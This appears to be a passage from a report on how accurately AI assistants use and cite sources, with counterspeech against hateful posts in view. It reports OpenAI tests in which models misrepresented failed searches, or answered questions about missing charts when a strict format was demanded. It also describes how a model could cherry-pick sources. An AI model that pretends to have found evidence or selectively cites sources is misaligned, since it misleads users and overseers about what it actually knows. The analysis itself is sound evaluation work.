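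Differences between the graders may explain some of the remaining gap. A journalist who covers a story can spot omissions and muddled points that a language model with a search engine may miss. But public broadcasters also have an interest in the result, and the EBU and BBC use the report to call for more control over how assistants use publishers' content. A useful check would be to have journalists and a language model grade the same answers with the assistants' names removed.

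The study was the second round of the research, after a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025. Results improved somewhat between the two. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the test regularly, but no third round seems to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures. Those figures are too old to describe current assistants.

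### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

An accurate answer can still have a bad citation. Suppose a reply contains four factual sentences. Three have links, and two of the linked pages support the sentence they are attached to. Two-thirds of the citations are good, but only half of the factual sentences have a good citation. A test of citations needs both numbers, because a model could get a perfect score on the first by linking only its safest claim.

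The broadcasters' figure of 31% is the share of responses with at least one serious sourcing problem, so a response with ten good links and one misleading one may count the same as a response with no sources at all. Their results show that bad sourcing was common in 2025, but not what share of links failed to support the text.

In a guide published alongside the study, the EBU and BBC list several kinds of sourcing error. An assistant can invent a source or a link, attribute a claim to an outlet that did not make it, or credit the wrong publisher for a story that came from a news agency. An invented link is the easiest to catch because the page does not open, whereas someone has to read a real page to find that it does not contain the claim.

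Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Bystanders who see a reply under a hateful post may be even less likely to click, so a link can make a claim look trustworthy without anyone checking it. The author of the post, however, has good reason to open the link.

### When the search fails

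When a search tool returns an error or nothing useful, a model may write as if it had found something. OpenAI tested this by asking questions that required a search while making every search fail. GPT-5.2 misrepresented what had happened in 9.1% of cases, and GPT-5.1 in 9.4%. The GPT-6 Astra report describes a similar test in which the model had no working search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

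Another OpenAI test suggests that the wording of a request can affect how often a model gives an unsupported answer. The researchers asked questions about charts but removed the charts, so the model should have said that the image was missing. When the prompt required a specific format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8% of the time. With looser instructions, it did so 54% of the time. GPT-5.1's rate was about 34% with both kinds of prompt. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over abstaining.

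A request for "three statistics that show migrants benefit the economy" creates the same conflict if the search finds only two. The UN and EU counterspeech system also creates it by requiring the model to use the retrieved evidence, even if none of it fits the message. It would be safer to ask for up to three statistics and to state that a reply with none is acceptable.

### From answers to arguments

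Some of these results should carry over to persuasive text about groups. A model that can find a figure and copy it correctly into a news summary can also do so in a reply to a hateful post. Search should also help with obscure facts here, if a reliable source exists. For a single well-defined statistic from a national census, an error rate of around 1% seems a reasonable guess for the best current models with search.

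Many claims about social groups are less well defined than the questions in FACTS Search. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if three people agreed that it had one correct answer and that the answer was unlikely to change within five years. A question about the number of Muslims in Britain would fail the second condition, and one about the crime rate among migrants would fail both. A benchmark needs stable answers, but these rules exclude the kind of question on which models tend to mix up years, territories and definitions.

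The documents in FACTS Grounding are also mostly neutral business, legal and medical texts, and the designers avoided requests for creative writing, which are closer to requests for persuasive text. OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT conversations presumably includes some one-sided essays, but its published rates do not separate them from other conversations. The EBU's headline figures combine all topics, so they don't show whether the assistants did worse on migration, religion or gender.

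*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but still subtly legitimised conspiracy theories and harmful narratives. The models were vulnerable to gradual or sympathetic questioning. Better search would not prevent this, because the problem was the context and judgement in the answers.

The biggest difference from question answering is that a model writing an argument can choose its claims. A model asked for the employment rate of migrants in Aldmere has to give a figure or reply that it has none, but a model defending those migrants can leave out employment and use a fact it has found. A model that keeps to facts it has found could therefore make fewer unsupported claims in an argument than in a quiz.

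The same freedom lets a model pick the source that best suits its argument. Suppose five honestly conducted surveys put the employment rate of Aldmere's adult migrants at 71%, 74%, 75%, 76% and 82%. A good assistant asked for the rate would answer "about 75%". It might cite the 82% if asked to defend the migrants, and the 71% if asked to attack them. Each link would lead to a page that supports the sentence, so a test of grounding or citations would find no error in either text, even though their readers would be given employment rates 11 percentage points apart.
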